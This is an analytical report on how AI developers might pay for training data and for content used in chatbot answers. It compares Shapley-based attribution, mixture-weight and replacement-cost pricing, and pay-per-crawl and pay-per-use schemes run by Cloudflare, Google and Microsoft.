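An alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, uses records of how the data was produced. The developer first puts the sources into groups, with originals before anything made from them. The method then averages each source's contribution only over the orders that follow this sequence. In the example, A and C form the first group and B the second. A gets 50, C gets 20 and B gets nothing, because the model already has A when B is added.

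The method also gives credit for checking data, which matters if a market is to reward reliability. Suppose a dataset alone gives a score of 60 and an expert's corrections raise it to 70. The corrections are useless without the dataset, so the ordinary Shapley value gives 65 points to the dataset and 5 to the expert. The asymmetric version gives the expert all 10 points that the corrections added. It also gives full credit to useful new data made from old data. In the simulations, one group of such additions improved the models but received almost no credit under the ordinary Shapley value.

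These values depend on knowing who copied whom. A developer's records might show only the copy, because software that removes near-duplicates, such as the Olmo team's, can discard the original. If the records wrongly treat B as the original, B gets 50 points and A gets nothing. How unrelated sources are grouped can also matter. Putting C in the second group with B would raise A's value to 60 and cut C's to 10. Zheng and colleagues have a way to report the range of values when the records allow more than one grouping, but the parties would still have to agree on a payment within that range.

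The precise version of In-Run Data Shapley handles copies without any records by lowering a document's value when similar ones appear in the same batch. This stops copies from multiplying the total payment, but the method can't tell the original from the copies.

### Are the scores good enough to pay on?

Noisy scores can be useful for filtering, because mistakes about individual documents matter less when a developer is removing millions of documents. They matter more when a score determines how much one musician or publisher is paid. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much noise a payment system can tolerate, using AI music as its case.

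In their model, each creator receives a fixed fee plus a royalty, which is a share of the revenue that the attribution score credits to the creator's catalogue. Noise in the score makes the royalty unpredictable. The team measures how well the score tracks the truth with a quantity they call informativeness:

I = Cov(score, true contribution) / Var(score).

This is the average rise in the true contribution when the score rises by one unit. With purely random noise it lies between 0, for a useless score, and 1, for a perfect one. The recommended royalty rate is

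I / α,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, where α measures how much the creator dislikes unpredictable income. A creator with α = 2 would receive half the revenue credited to their catalogue if the scores were perfect, and 5% if I were 0.1. The fixed fee makes up the rest of what the creator needs to take part.

Zhang and colleagues measured I by training an audio model on music from 22 artists, then retraining it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They compared the effect of each omission on 200 generated pieces of music with the scores from two attribution methods. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for a royalty to do better than a fixed fee, and at α = 2 none did. In a second test, with 100 artists and a model that writes melodies and harmonies as symbols, neither LoGra nor TRAK was precise enough for any artist.

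The two audio methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. For several artists, one method gave a positive score and the other a negative one. Under a contract that paid in proportion to the raw scores, payments could therefore vary greatly with the method used. The team estimates that closing half the gap between current and perfect attribution would require a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

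The case against royalties depends partly on the model's assumptions. A company that only wants to maximise profit would choose a fixed fee even with perfect scores, because creators dislike variable income and the company would have to compensate them for it. The model yields a royalty only when somebody, such as a regulator, also wants payments to follow contributions. The main calculation treats the quality of the music as fixed, so it leaves out the chance that royalties would encourage better work. Because the experiment used only one retraining for each audio catalogue, some of the apparent error in the scores could come from random differences between training runs.

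A fixed fee for factual text would avoid arbitrary payments, but a buyer could reward a publisher for greater accuracy only when renewing the deal.

### Can the parties manipulate the scores?

Zhang and colleagues show that creators who report their own scores can gain by understating how much those scores vary. This leaves the average unchanged but makes the risk look lower, and no contract of the kind they study can prevent it. They recommend that the platform calculate the scores itself or that an outside auditor oversee the process.

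A platform that must pay creators has a reason to prefer that they receive low attribution scores. In *FU-AUTHOR*, a workshop paper from Dartmouth College, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with an independent auditor in charge of attribution. The developer could only choose how to continue training its own model. It could not alter the creators' texts, change the attribution method or see its results.

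The researchers trained a small model on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They treated five books as free for the developer to use and the other 15 as requiring payment to their authors. For each piece of generated text they checked, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores. The 15 books' authors initially received about 72 cents of every dollar.

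After ordinary kinds of post-training, the authors' share fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. One author's share fell by 88.6% under TRAK. Keating and colleagues suggest that gradient-based scores tend to be higher for text that a model has learned less well, so post-training can move credit from one work to another by changing how well the model has learned each. Choe and colleagues found a related weakness in basic influence functions, which often gave the highest values to unusual documents with very large gradients. They adjusted their scores to reduce the effect.

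The model in the Dartmouth study had only about 11 million parameters and predicted text one character at a time. The strongest version of the post-training also reduced its accuracy at predicting the next character in the paid authors' books from 0.681 to 0.484. The researchers argue that the model kept what was valuable in those books, because a language model used as a judge matched its output to the right book 82.1% of the time, up from 67.4%. But that test measures style, and a company selling medical or legal answers would care much more about the loss of accuracy.

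The mildest version lowered the authors' share by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra, while accuracy fell to 0.605. An author would find even a shift of that size hard to challenge, because the developer would have ordinary technical reasons for its training choices. Such a shift could also happen by accident. A contract that based payments on these scores would need rules for model updates, because an update could change every author's share even if the books and users' questions stayed the same.

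Keating and colleagues tested two methods on English-language books, plays and scripts, and they do not claim that every attribution-based payment has this flaw. They plan to repeat the work on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

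## Can training data be priced without tracing each document?

A contract could avoid unstable attribution scores by setting one price for a whole class of text, such as journalism or academic papers. Researchers have proposed basing that price on either the class's contribution, estimated from records that developers already keep, or the estimated cost of writing the text again.

### Anthropic's 2021 memo

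In the summer of 2021, within months of Anthropic's founding, its leaders circulated a memo on paying for training data, titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", which later became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from a group that campaigns for shared ownership of AI, describes the memo's plan as giving people whose work helped train a model a stake in it, much like shareholders, in proportion to their contribution. GPP's *AI firms and paying for content revisited*, an article about the memo, quotes it as rejecting a flat rate in favour of "a fraction of the profits".

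RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) credited the framework to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The group later wrote that nobody knows who wrote the memo, but that Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones left notes in the margins. Amodei doubted that the market would reach this arrangement without help, because of "collective action problems or blunt government action". A company that pays for data is at a disadvantage if its competitors train on the same text for free, and no AI company has adopted the plan.

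Stakes can be proportional to contribution only if contribution can be measured. Anthropic seems to have made its own estimates, since the exhibits in the case include a "Financial Model for Valuing Tokens from Different Sources". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) let the company keep the financial figures secret because they would also show how much each source affects a model's performance.

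### Dividing a payment by the data mixture

*How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, by the economist Weyl and the computer scientist Castro Fernandez, argues that training data can be priced without valuing each document. Developers already decide how much weight to give each kind of text in training, and the paper treats those weights as a guide to relative value. A developer might, for example, give journalism more weight than social media comments. Scaling laws, combined with economic theory, would then show how much of the model's total value came from data.

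In the simplest version of this idea, a source with mixture weight k receives

payment = k × P,

where P is the total that the developer pays for data. If P were $100 million and the developer used Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, the owners of web pages would share $76.1 million and the owners of academic PDFs $13.6 million. Wikipedia and Wikibooks would get $40,000 between them. Per token, the rule pays more for text that the developer repeats. A page that the model reads four times earns four times as much as a page of the same length that it reads once.

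RadicalxChange expects such payments to go mostly to data that measurably improves a model, which would show people what data is worth creating next. But a source's weight in the training mix only partly reflects its judged value. Free web pages get a large weight partly because they are free and plentiful, and a scarce source gets a small weight in a long training run. Sedova and colleagues found that repeating data for 15 passes can still be useful. At 15 passes, an archive of 10 billion tokens makes up 15% of a training run of one trillion tokens, but only 1.5% of a run of ten trillion. The owner's share of the payments would be 90% smaller in the longer run, even though the model trains on the archive the same number of times.

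A source's weight also depends on what else is in the mixture. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) cites repeated findings that datasets from different fields interact when developers combine them. In *Bartz*, lawyers for the book authors cited a statement that maths and science books improve a model's coding. If those books help mainly in combination with computer code, the benefit comes from both sources, and the weights don't show how to divide it.

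#### The last passage and the whole source

Even a perfect mixture would not measure what each source is worth in total. At the best mixture, moving a little weight from one source to another cannot lower the loss. This means that the effect on the loss of a little more weight is the same for every source in use:

∂L/∂k₁ = ∂L/∂k₂ = … = ∂L/∂kₙ.

The developer keeps adding passages from a source until another one would help no more than a passage from elsewhere. The source's weight shows where the developer stopped, but not how much the earlier passages helped.

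Suppose a drug reference raises a model's test score by 20 points when it makes up 1% of training, and adding more of it does nothing. Each 1% of training on web pages adds half a point. The best mixture is 1% drug reference and 99% web pages, for a total of 69.5 points. The reference contributes 29% of those points but would receive 1% of the money if payment were divided by share of training.

Weights can match importance under the right conditions. If the benefit of each source grows with the logarithm of its weight, so that the total benefit is

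c₁ ln k₁ + c₂ ln k₂ + … + cₙ ln kₙ,

then the best weights are exactly proportional to the constants c₁ to cₙ. This is not an absurd assumption, because accuracy followed roughly this pattern in Gaber and colleagues' experiment with invented facts. However, the experiments in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* found sudden jumps. The researchers mixed invented biographies with web text, and the amount a model learned from the biographies could change abruptly as its size or their share of the mixture increased. A developer who chose weights by testing small models could therefore badly undervalue a source packed with facts.

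#### Does accuracy affect the weights?

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, by Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, presents a way to find the best weights for any target domain. Because the weights depend on the target, accuracy affects them only if the developer chooses a target that rewards it, such as current clinical guidelines. The same is true of attribution scores.

Even with a good target, if a whole class has one price, a careful medical publisher and a careless one would earn the same amount per token if the developer sampled their text equally often. If the careful publisher supplied 2% of the class, it would pay all the costs of its fact-checking but receive only 2% of any increase in the class's payment.

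A weight also can't be negative. The medical misinformation in Alber and colleagues' experiment made up 0.001% of the training tokens, so if the developer didn't notice it, its supplier would collect $1,000 from the $100 million.

### Setting the total with a scaling law

For N parameters and D training tokens, the scaling law gives the loss as L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. Computing costs are proportional to N × D, so 1% more parameters costs the same as 1% more tokens. A developer with a fixed computing budget gets the lowest loss when

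aA/N^a = bB/D^b.

At this point, a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in tokens lower the loss equally. If more parameters helped more, the developer could lower the loss by training a larger model on less text. With the 2022 constants and one trillion tokens, either increase lowers the loss by about 0.0005.

The two effects are equal because of how computing costs grow, and they would still be equal if the constants in the formula were different. Their equality therefore doesn't show that data deserves half of a model's revenue. The calculation also treats text as free and plentiful. Under those conditions, a developer adds tokens until the last one is worth only the computing needed to process it, which leaves nothing for its owner.

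The formula also doesn't connect loss to money. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas propose treating data as a factor of production, like labour or machinery, but leave open how to value it. In standard economic theory, an input bought in a competitive market can earn a share of revenue equal to the percentage rise in revenue divided by the percentage increase in the input. Suppose that lowering the loss by 0.001 raises revenue by 1%. Then 1% more data raises revenue by 0.5%, and data's share is 50%. Parameters would earn the other 50%, leaving nothing for the company's researchers or brand. If the same fall in loss raises revenue by only 0.1%, data's share is 5%.

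This way of setting the total could also reward developers for using more text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) note in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers increasingly prefer adding training data to adding parameters, partly because smaller models cost less to run. Beyond the optimal amount of text, each further 1% lowers the loss by less, so data's calculated share falls, and a developer could train on more of other people's writing while owing them a smaller percentage.

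#### The Mather estimate

Mather Economics, an analytics firm for the publishing industry, estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. According to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, Mather used the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and an economic model that incorporates scaling laws. Mather released the estimate on November 12, 2026, the same day as news of the first licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which sells access to many publishers' content together.

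For the share to be 15% in the example above, a fall of 0.001 in the loss would have to raise revenue by 0.3%. For a share of 35%, it would have to raise revenue by 0.7%. Any estimate of this kind depends on a similar assumption about sales, which a scaling law cannot supply. Mather also works in an industry that would benefit from a high figure.

The estimate is far above current prices. At 15% to 35%, an AI company with $10 billion in revenue would pay publishers $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, or 30 to 70 times the average annual value of News Corp's deal with OpenAI. The 2021 memo instead based payments on profits, so the same company would owe nothing under that plan if it made no profit.

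If customers paid more for reliable answers, greater accuracy could increase a total based on revenue. But every source would share the increase in proportion to its weight, including sources that made the answers worse.

### Would developers change or hide their mixtures?

Weyl and Castro Fernandez are right that companies already have records of their training mixtures and scaling laws, so the method takes much less work than tracing documents. But they chose those mixtures when most of the text was free, and having to pay for it could change their choices.

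An advantage of setting a fixed total separately is that the developer can't save money by moving weight from one source to another. It can still save money if the total falls when it uses more text that it doesn't pay for, such as books whose copyright has expired or text written by its own models.

Small changes would be tempting because they raise the loss so little. Near the best mixture, the rise in loss is roughly proportional to the square of the change in weight, while the saving is proportional to the change itself. If moving 10 percentage points of weight to free text raises the loss by 0.01 and saves $10 million, moving 2 points would raise the loss by only 0.0004 and still save $2 million.

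A developer could also change what it counts. It could have a language model rephrase newspaper articles and record the result as synthetic text, or use the best sources in a later training stage that the contract leaves out. A source that supplied 5% of the 100-billion-token stage after Olmo 3's main pretraining would make up less than 0.1% of the tokens in both stages combined, so its payment would depend heavily on which mixture the contract used.

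Valuing sources individually creates similar problems. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that payments based on leave-one-out or Shapley values can lead participants in a data market to overstate or understate what they report. Mixture pricing gives sellers less to misreport, but it relies on figures from the company that pays.

Outsiders would find those figures hard to check. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Anthropic keep secret most of a table of the training data sources for Claude 1, a 2023 model. The judge saw "obvious competitive import" in the breakdown even if it was out of date. Anthropic had to disclose each source's share of unique tokens, but it could withhold every source label except "Books" and "Academic". Those shares show how much unique text each source supplied, but a mixture weight also depends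 on how often the developer repeated that text.

An independent auditor could check the records without publishing them. A collective payment scheme, like the one for the European Union in Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), would need such an auditor before it could rely on mixture weights.

### What would it cost to write the text again?

Kandpal and Raffel estimate replacement cost, the cost of paying people to write a model's training text from scratch, which doesn't require the developer's private records. They assume a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, and a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves almost no time for thought, research or editing. This comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or about $150 for a 70,000-word novel.

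They applied this rate to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the results with the models' estimated training costs, including hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries. Writing the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. Of ten organisations that train models, the text would have cost eight more than 10% of their annual revenue, and three of them more than 100%. At the same rate, the text used to pretrain Olmo 3 would cost about $9.5 billion to write.

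Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing. They conclude that paying the people who wrote the training data should be the largest expense in building a language model. They recognise that few companies could pay such sums in advance, and suggest that researchers study royalties as an alternative.

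#### Cost is not value

Replacement cost can be far too high or far too low as a guide to price. The text already exists, so a buyer does not need anyone to write it again and will pay no more than the cost of the cheapest substitute. A book of 130,000 tokens would cost $209 to write at Kandpal and Raffel's rate, while using free web text instead would cost 11 cents in extra computing in the earlier example. Yet Microsoft paid $5,000 for a HarperCollins title.

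Adding up replacement costs across models also counts the same work repeatedly. Many developers train on the same pages from Common Crawl. If ten companies each paid the full cost of writing a page, its author would receive that cost ten times. Splitting the cost would require deciding how many companies to divide it among, and that number would change whenever another company trained on the page.

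The method can also count wages for text that no person wrote. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, the 8 trillion machine-written tokens in the data for Arcee's Trinity model would cost about $12.8 billion to write. Most of those tokens rephrase web text that people contributed to, but the word count does not measure how much people contributed.

If developers had to pay replacement cost, they would also use much less text. Let f be a developer's total payment for text divided by its computing cost. The best balance of model size and training data would then satisfy

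bB/D^b = (1 + f) × aA/N^a.

If a developer paid ten times as much for text as for computing, 1% more text would have to lower the loss 11 times as much as 1% more parameters to be worth its cost. The developer would instead train a larger model on less text, or repeat the text it had. If payment became compulsory, creators would therefore not receive the amounts Kandpal and Raffel estimate.

Kandpal and Raffel could reply that they are asking what companies owe for people's work, and that this debt does not depend on how easily a company could have used something else. They illustrate the opposing view with a software engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, makes the company's software faster and is promoted. Few people would expect the engineer to pay the blogger. A company that copies trillions of words to build a commercial product is in a different position,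 but even if it owes the writers something, the cost of writing the text does not determine how much.

#### Does checking raise the cost?

Kandpal and Raffel's estimates ignore the quality of the text, including its accuracy, partly because most developers disclose how much data they used but not what it contained. By word count, a clinical guideline costs the same to replace as a forum thread of equal length. Deleting the outdated advice on sacituzumab govitecan from the urology guideline would by itself have slightly lowered the guideline's estimated replacement cost.

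A price based on what publishers spend would include the cost of checking. *Britannica*'s publisher spent about 80 cents a word, nearly 400 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate, and some of that presumably paid for research and editing. But this price would reward publishers for spending, whether or not the spending prevented errors. A review that found nothing wrong would raise the price as much as an equally expensive one that corrected a dangerous dose.

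Replacement cost is most useful when no substitute exists and the buyer would have to commission the text. If a developer needs reliable doses for a rare disease and only one publisher has them, the developer's alternative is to pay doctors to compile and check a new reference. The cost of that work, including the checking if the developer insists on it, limits what the publisher can charge.

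## How should sources be paid when their content is used in an answer?

A company can record each time its chatbot consults a drug reference, even if it can't tell how much that reference contributed to training. A chatbot that searches before answering reads only a short list of pages, and its software can log the pages it read for each question. The company can also test a page's effect on an answer by removing the page and generating the answer again, without training a new model.

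Payment for answers is therefore much more practical than payment for training. The parties still have to agree on which event earns the money.

### Crawls, retrievals, citations and contributions

An AI company can count a crawl each time its software fetches a web page, often to store a copy. It can count a retrieval when its search software selects the page for a question, and a citation when the answer credits the page. It can also try to judge the page's contribution, or how much it improved the answer.

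The number of times a page is crawled can differ greatly from the number of times it is used in answers. In *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 post for the internet company Cloudflare, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value". A chatbot might use one page in 1,000 answers after a single crawl, while another page is crawled 50 times and never used. Paying one cent per crawl would earn the first page one cent and the second 50 cents, whereas paying one cent per use would earn the first $10 and the second nothing.

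According to Conroy, more than half of the pages that well-behaved crawlers fetch haven't changed since the last visit. Websites also can't tell from a crawl what the content will be used for. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that AI training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 and mixed-purpose crawlers for over 36% of activity. A website that charges a mixed-purpose crawler can't tell how much of the money is for answers.

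Retrievals are closer to what the user sees, but most retrieved pages don't reach the answer. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites research by the marketing company AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that ChatGPT's answers used only about 15% of the material it retrieved. Citations, by contrast, miss some sources that matter. In a study of 1.4 million prompts that Pachal also cites, ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit to understand subjects but rarely credited it. A company that pays for each citation also has a reason to cite less.

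### Charging crawlers for access

More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, so Cloudflare can stop a crawler before it reaches those sites. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) announced a way for site owners to charge crawlers for every visit. A crawler either agrees to pay when it requests a page or receives a "402 Payment Required" message with the price. In the original version, the owner set one price for the whole site and chose whether each crawler could enter free, had to pay, or was blocked.

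In June 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing business introduced a similar system that sends the same 402 message. AWS (2026) describes it as a way to set prices for AI bots, meter their access and collect payment. Website owners can vary the price by section of the site, type of bot, or how thoroughly the bot has verified its identity.

Setting different prices for different sections at least lets a publisher charge for quality. A medical publisher could charge more for current guidelines than for old editions. But the bot has to decide whether to pay before it reads the page, so it can judge quality only by the publisher's reputation, and it may find the same advice free on another website. Both systems charge for access, so a page that gives the wrong dose earns as much per visit as a correct page at the same price.

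Charging for access works only if bots that don't pay can't get in. The magazine publisher People Inc. told Pachal that tens of thousands of distinct bots try to take its content every day, and that it blocks all but 38. At the *Financial Times*, one trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses.

Another weakness of pay-per-crawl is that it doesn't pay publishers when their pages are resold. Data brokers crawl the web and sell access to their copies, often to AI developers. One of them, Exa, charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. If Exa crawled a page once and delivered it 10,000 times, it would collect $10, while the publisher would be paid for a single crawl.

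Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI also pays the company for hints about when pages change (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). These hints could help a chatbot replace outdated advice sooner and avoid unnecessary crawls, though they don't show whether the new version of a page is correct.

### Paying when an answer uses the content

In July 2026 Cloudflare began moving from Pay Per Crawl to Pay Per Use with two experiments. In one, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. In the other, with You.com, an AI agent can buy a specific piece of premium content when the agent needs it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either.

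Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a wider test on September 30. AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts. Cloudflare can count crawls itself because they pass through its network, but a use happens inside the AI company's own system, so publishers depend on the company that owes them money to report it.

ProRata, an AI search company, shares advertising revenue instead. According to Woahn, who co-founded a company that helps publishers license content to AI companies, ProRata shows advertisements beside its answers and gives half of the revenue to the publishers whose content contributed. If an answer earned two cents and ProRata credited a medical site with 60% of it, the site would receive 0.6 cents. The payment depends on what advertisers will spend as well as on the site's contribution, so the site could earn almost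 nothing from a correct answer about a rare disease, even if the answer was worth a great deal to the patient.

Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, with partners including the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and USA Today's owner. According to Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, the marketplace is meant to pay publishers for "delivered value" and report usage to them, but Microsoft did not explain in the announcement how it would calculate that value. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, and their paper proposes a way to calculate it.

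| Programme | What earns a payment | What determines the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Pay Per Crawl | A crawler fetches a page | The website owner's price |
| Amazon's AI traffic monetization | A bot or agent requests protected content | The website owner's price |
| Ceramic, through Cloudflare | Content appears in search results | Ceramic's payment model |
| ProRata | Content contributes to an answer | Half the advertising revenue, divided by estimated contribution |
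| Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace | "Delivered value" | Left open in the announcement |
| Google AI contribution pilot | Google judges the contribution meaningful | Google's undisclosed calculation |

### Google's AI contribution pilot

Google has avoided the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI signed with news publishers. In September 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported that Google was quietly testing payments for content that contributes "significantly" to answers from its Gemini chatbot and AI search features.

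A publisher that joins sees a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, with no explanation of how Google calculated it. Google pays only when it judges that the content made a meaningful contribution, so a page can appear in many answers and earn nothing.

Google pays roughly 100 publishers for AI Overviews (The Information, *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*), and the amounts vary widely. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises The Information's findings on payouts. Several small and midsize publishers said they received about 0.1% of their advertising revenue, or $5,000 for a website that earns $5 million from advertisements. Some smaller sites earned less than $1,000 over several months, while one early participant was on course for more than $1 million a year.

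Publishers also said that subjects with keen niche interest and less competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Google may pay more for information it can't easily find elsewhere, or people may ask it more questions about those subjects. Nobody outside the company can tell these explanations apart without knowing how it calculates payments.

Google does describe the pilot's purpose partly in terms of accuracy. Erickson, in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a June 2026 company statement, says the pilot is for websites that contribute to the "freshness and factuality" of AI answers. But a publisher whose payment rose after it corrected an article couldn't tell whether the correction was the reason or whether more people had asked about the subject that month. Publishers therefore can't respond to a reward for accuracy, even if Google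 offers one.

Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looks more like legal cover than a serious payout. Google can hold payments down more easily if publishers fear losing their place in ordinary search results for refusing AI use. Abu-Fadel notes that Britain's competition regulator has required Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features without that penalty. The European Commission is investigating the same problem.

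### Paying for facts and comments

Mobius and colleagues propose a payment calculation that publishers could check. They argue that an article is too large a unit for a market in AI answers, because a chatbot takes a fact from one article and a quotation from another. Other publishers have often reported the same fact, as they are legally free to do. The team therefore proposes paying for blocks, short statements that each express one fact or comment.

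The system builds an index before any user asks a question:

1. A language model breaks each new article into blocks. News blocks record events, such as an attack or a vote. Commentary blocks record opinions, reactions and context.
2. The software attaches each comment to the event it concerns. "This decision was a mistake" could refer to any number of decisions, so it has no clear meaning alone.
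3. The software merges blocks from different publishers that mean the same thing, and lists every publisher that carried the statement and when.

When a user asks a question, a search engine retrieves articles as usual, but the chatbot reads their blocks instead of the full text. It cites the blocks it relied on, and the payment software looks up who published them. A publisher can be paid for a fact even if the search engine retrieved somebody else's article.

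The method also reduces computation, because the chatbot processes a shared fact once instead of several times. Across the team's test questions, it cut the text given to the model by 54%, from 35.1 million tokens to 16.0 million. The team did not test whether the answers were as good.

#### Three ways to divide the money

Let V be the payment for an answer that cites n blocks, each worth V/n. Under equal sharing, every publisher that carried a block gets the same part of its value. If m_b publishers carried block b, a publisher receives

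(V/n) × Σ 1/m_b,

where the sum covers the cited blocks that it published. Under the first-reporter rule, the earliest publisher of each block takes its whole value, so a publisher receives

(V/n) × (number of cited blocks it published first),

with ties split evenly.

The third rule pays for indispensability and assumes that an incomplete answer is worthless. Imagine adding the publishers one at a time in a random order until together they can supply every cited block. The publisher that completes the answer takes everything, and its payment is

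V × (probability that it completes the answer).

Suppose an answer contains a fact and a comment worth $1 each. Publisher P1 reported the fact first, and P2 and P3 repeated it. Only P2 has the comment.

| Rule | P1 receives | P2 receives | P3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | $0.33 | $1.33 | $0.33 |
| First reporter | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Indispensability | $0.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |

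Equal sharing splits the dollar for the fact three ways and gives P2 the dollar for the comment. The first-reporter rule gives the dollar for the fact to P1. Under the indispensability rule, P2 gets both dollars because it has both the fact and the comment. Adding P2 always completes the answer, whichever sources are already included, so P1 and P3 earn nothing, even though P1 broke the story.

Mobius and colleagues derive all three rules from one model of a reader who works through the publishers' articles and ignores anything already seen. The reader's satisfaction after learning a fraction x of the answer is

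u(x) = x^α,

and each publisher earns the increase in satisfaction that it causes. With α = 1, every block is worth the same. If the reader takes the publishers in random order, the result is equal sharing, and if the reader follows the order of publication, it is the first-reporter rule. As α grows, a partial answer becomes worth less and less, and a random order leads to the indispensability rule.

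Values of α in between give a compromise. With α = 2, half an answer is worth a quarter of a full one. In the example, P2 then receives $1.67, and P1 and P3 receive $0.17 each.

Each rule is also a Shapley value, the average marginal contribution used to value training data, but with a different utility function. Equal sharing values a group of publishers by the number of blocks it can supply, while the first-reporter rule counts only the blocks its members reported first. The parties therefore have to decide what they want to reward, because the mathematics alone can't show which rule is fair.

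#### The test on 1,974 questions

The team tested the rules on news about the war between Iran and the United States, using questions that people typed into a major search engine during one hour on June 28, 2026. The index covered 7,553 web pages from 1,375 publishers, and merging reduced 377,238 statements to 64,419 distinct blocks. The system produced 1,974 answers that cited at least one block, and these answers cited about 11 blocks each on average.

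The researchers labelled 137 publishers as premium before calculating any payments. Most were national newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters with substantial reporting operations. The label roughly indicates which publishers spend money on reporting, and the researchers say it is not a judgement of quality.

The payments were calculated twice, once counting only the publishers whose articles the search engine had retrieved for the question, and once using the full index.

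| | Retrieved articles only | Full index |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publishers per cited block | 1.23 | 22.4 |
| Cited blocks with only one publisher | 86.2% | 27.2% |
| Premium publishers' share, equal sharing | 53.8% | 41.9% |
| Premium publishers' share, first reporter | 53.4–54.1% | 46.3–49.6% |

If a system compares only the retrieved articles, most facts will appear to have a single source. In the example, the search engine might retrieve P3's report of the fact and a column by P2 that contains only the comment. Each would then appear to be the sole source of its block, and all three rules would pay P2 and P3 $1 each and P1 nothing.

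Mobius and colleagues conclude that methods which examine only the retrieved documents can't support a meaningful choice between payment rules. Removing a document and generating the answer again has the same limitation. If the answer gets worse without P3's article, P3 gets the credit, even though the search engine could have retrieved P1's article instead. The researchers still consider such tests useful for checking whether a chatbot relied on what it cites. They point to a 2023 study of AI search engines in which the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

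With the full index, the first-reporter rule gave premium publishers roughly 4.5 to 7.7 percentage points more of the money than equal sharing did. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors into up to one in five of the index's publisher records, the gap stayed between 7.6 and 8.1 points. They spread the errors evenly, though, and a real language model might make more mistakes with some kinds of publisher than with others.

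Premium publishers did best in the table, with about 54%, when the system ignored the full index, presumably because the search engine retrieved them more often than the many small sites that carried the same facts. The index would help a premium publisher that often breaks stories, but as a group these publishers would earn more if the system paid only for retrieved articles.

The test covers one search system and one heavily reported story, and fewer publishers probably repeat each fact on most subjects. The "full" index also includes only pages that the search engine retrieved for at least one of the questions. A larger index would include more copies and, the researchers argue, widen the gap between the rules.

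### Who loses under each rule?

Equal sharing is worst for publishers whose stories others repeat. On average, 35 publishers carried each cited news block, and when 35 publishers share the payment for a fact, the one that reported it first receives less than three cents of every dollar. Commentary blocks had only about six publishers on average, and almost half had just one. Premium publishers therefore received 38% of the money for news but 48% of the money for commentary. A newsroom paid this way could earn more by employing fewer reporters and more columnists.

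The choice of payment rule can make a very large difference to a single publisher. One premium outlet ranked 29th under equal sharing, with 0.62% of the money, and third under the first-reporter rule, with 4.70%. If the total were $10 million, its payment would rise from $62,000 to $470,000.

The first-reporter rule pays only the publisher that reported the information first. Of the 1,103 publishers that carried at least one cited block, 34.6% received no money, and the top 50 publishers' share rose from 50.1% to 68.5%. Publishers that expect no payment have little reason to join, which would leave gaps in the index. Among premium publishers, only the American ones gained. Their share rose from 20.1% to 28.7%, while the share of premium publishers elsewhere fell from 21.8% to 20.9%. The search product that supplied the pages serves mainly American users, so this may not be true of other markets.

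Bad timestamps could also distort the payments. Only a third of the premium publishers' pages had an exact publication time, compared with 58% of other publishers' pages. When a page gave only a date, the software recorded midnight, which made the article look like one of the first that day. These midnight times could help premium publishers as easily as hurt them, although Mobius and colleagues say the missing times count against them. The premium publishers' share was 49.6% with the recorded times and 46.8% when the researchers treated all articles from the same day as tied.

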